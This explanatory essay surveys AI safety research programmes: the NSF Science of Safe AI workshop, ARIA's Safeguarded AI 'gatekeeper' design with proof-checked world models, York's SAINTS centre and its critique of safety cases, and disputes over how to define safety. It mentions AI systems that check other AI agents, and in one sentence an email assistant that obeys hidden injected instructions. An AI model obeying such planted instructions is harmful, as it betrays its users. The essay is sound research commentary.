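The grant holders presented their work at a workshop in Philadelphia on 26 February 2025. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists 21 short talks. Claire Tomlin of Berkeley spoke about learning safety certificates, a family of functions that includes barrier functions. Nikolai Matni spoke about domain randomisation, which means designing a controller on many varied versions of a system so that it works on an unknown one. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke about the impossibility of strong watermarks, which are hidden marks in AI output that an attacker couldn't remove without spoiling the output.

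The programme has also brought control engineers into contact with language model research. Two people at the workshop, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fernández Fisac, later co-authored the paper on ReGuard, the filter that steers AI agents back to safety. Both had worked on safe control for years, so their attendance doesn't show that the programme led to ReGuard.

The NSF would count the programme as a success if developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe in unpredictable surroundings, and support the explanation with rigorous evidence. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report on the workshop organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a research agenda but doesn't assess progress towards that goal. Its account of current methods suggests the goal is still far off. Formal verification gives the strongest guarantees but is hard to apply to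 large networks. The networks in ACAS Xu, a popular verification benchmark, help drones avoid other aircraft and have only 300 hidden units each. Statistical methods can handle larger systems, but they can miss rare events and become unreliable when the inputs change.

### Safeguarded AI and the world model

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was more ambitious. Its Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million to develop safety guarantees for AI with numbers attached. The programme follows a design that its founder, David Dalrymple, and many co-authors described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

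- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose, for example, that an AI proposes a schedule for the power stations on an electricity grid. The world model describes the lines, the weather and the demand for electricity, and the specification requires the chance of an overloaded line to be below one in 100,000 per day. If the verifier accepts a proof, the grid follows the schedule. Otherwise, the operators keep their old method. The operators rely on the proof, so nobody has to understand the AI. ARIA (2025) used the term "gatekeeper" for AI that protects against the risks of other AI agents in this way.

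The guarantee applies to the world model, and the real world may differ. Careful designers would therefore use a set $\mathcal{M}$ of possible models and require

$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $\pi$ is the AI's policy. If there is a probability $\delta$ that none of these models fits reality, the overall chance of harm could be as high as $\varepsilon + \delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 100,000 and $\delta$ at 1%, the upper limit is about 1%, so nearly all the risk that remains comes from the model and a better proof would hardly change it.

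The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has an equation for how a million people will react to a chatbot's advice, or for what someone will do with instructions for a weapon, whereas engineers have good equations for power lines. *Science of Safe AI* makes the general point that a system can fail when the assumptions behind its guarantee are false, and recommends stating those assumptions explicitly.

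The designers can reduce the problem without a perfect model. They can widen $\mathcal{M}$, for instance by allowing demand to exceed the forecast by 30%, so that reality is more likely to fall inside it. They can compare the model's predictions with sensor readings while the system is running and switch to a simpler, trusted controller when the two disagree, so the model has to be right only until the switch is complete. They can also restrict the AI to one well-understood task. ARIA planned to build AI for particular domains, mainly managing physical or computer systems, and wanted it to be both safer and better-performing than existing operations.

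These replies are convincing for a grid, where sensors detect trouble within seconds and operators have decades of experience with backup systems, but much less so for a general assistant. If the designers widen $\mathcal{M}$ to include everything the assistant's users might do, the verifier will probably reject almost every useful answer. Participants in the NSF workshop worried that planning for exaggerated worst cases could make a system less safe by making it too cautious. Also, no sensor would detect many of the most important harms in time.

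### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA divided the programme into technical areas. One group of researchers would build mathematical tools for writing and checking world models, another would do the machine learning needed to fit frontier AI into the design, and others would apply the results to real problems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also invited economists and social, legal and political scientists to work on how society could govern such systems.

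ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered a single grant of £18 million for the machine learning work, possibly to a new organisation. ARIA stopped the selection before awarding it. In an interview published on 28 November 2025, ARIA explained that the work now seemed much less valuable than at the start, because many of the capabilities it was meant to produce would probably soon exist anyway.

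In its revised plan from 2026, ARIA moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools. Another reason it gives for the change is that countries now seem less likely to agree in time on a gatekeeper system. It therefore wants to make society more resilient, and is applying the tools to cybersecurity first. It also mentions work with industrial partners to deliver more medicines on time at lower cost. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme.

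Spending £18 million on something AI companies are about to develop anyway would have been wasteful, and better proof tools could be useful whoever builds the rest. But ARIA had also hoped the cancelled work would provide much of the evidence that frontier AI can operate inside this design, through a proof of concept. Other researchers could still build one from ARIA's tools and commercial models. Until someone does, the case for a general-purpose gatekeeper is mostly theoretical.

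### The York doctoral centre

York's doctoral centre, SAINTS, takes a longer-term approach by training people in more than one of the fields. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, chose it in 2023 as one of 12 new doctoral centres in AI, which share £117 million. The centre brings together safety engineering, law and AI, so its students can learn both how to find hazards and who is liable when something goes wrong.

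One of its outputs is the critique of AI safety cases by Feakins and colleagues, whose three authors include a member of York's law school. They describe several misunderstandings between AI researchers and safety engineers:

- An influential AI paper recommended that reviewers look at "risk cases" alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report repeated the suggestion. But safety engineers had originally designed risk cases to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered the idea and rejected it.
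- Some AI researchers write about a "national security safety case". This would surprise many safety engineers, who have traditionally kept safety and security cases separate.
- Another AI paper took a 1997 Ministry of Defence standard to mean that a developer could stop testing after presenting one convincing safety case. In practice, the ministry expects people to keep reassessing a system until it goes out of service.

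The last of these misreadings could do real damage if a developer acted on it. Feakins and colleagues conclude that the two communities need to work together more closely. They have an interest in that conclusion, since their centre exists to promote such work, but readers can check their examples against the original standards. It is too early to judge the centre by its graduates, because the first students started in 2024 and a British doctorate at such a centre normally takes about four years.

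### Definitions, incentives and access

Participants at the NSF workshop couldn't agree on a single definition of "safety". Most of the grant holders came from control theory, robotics or formal methods, where safety usually means that a system stays within certain states, for example, that a small drone never hits the ceiling. For others it meant withstanding an attacker. A third group included people's perceptions in the definition, so a model that makes the right prediction for the wrong reason would count as unsafe. In programming language research the word can refer to type safety, a property of code, and in generative AI it can mean that a model doesn't make things up.

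These differences affect which research gets funded. The NSF excluded defence against attackers from its grants, but one of the workshop's four discussion groups dealt only with that topic, because attacks are a large part of what language model researchers mean by safety. An email assistant that obeys hidden instructions fails in both senses, because an attack makes it leave its safe states. A team that uses only one field's definition could easily miss the problem.

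Incentives are another obstacle. *Science of Safe AI* argues that AI companies give safety a lower priority because they find it hard to make money from it, and that governments should therefore fund academic research on it. But academics are rewarded for proofs in control theory and for benchmark scores in RL, and the work on barrier functions for language models is split in the same way. The NSF's rule that its larger projects include experiments on actual systems works against this division, but young researchers still have to satisfy reviewers in one field or the other.

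Outsiders also know too little about the systems that companies run. Meta was unusually open about BlenderBot 3. It published the model card, a logbook and much of the code, and its staff answered questions. Gilbert and colleagues still couldn't find out how Meta would weigh users' feedback against the labels it had paid for, or how it would update the filter that detects trolls. Less information is usually available about the most advanced models. The York team's example of a safety case, for instance, relies on published studies. Transluce will see OpenAI's safety case documents, but only for six weeks. A doctoral student who wanted to find out whether safety cases change a company's decisions would need access for years.
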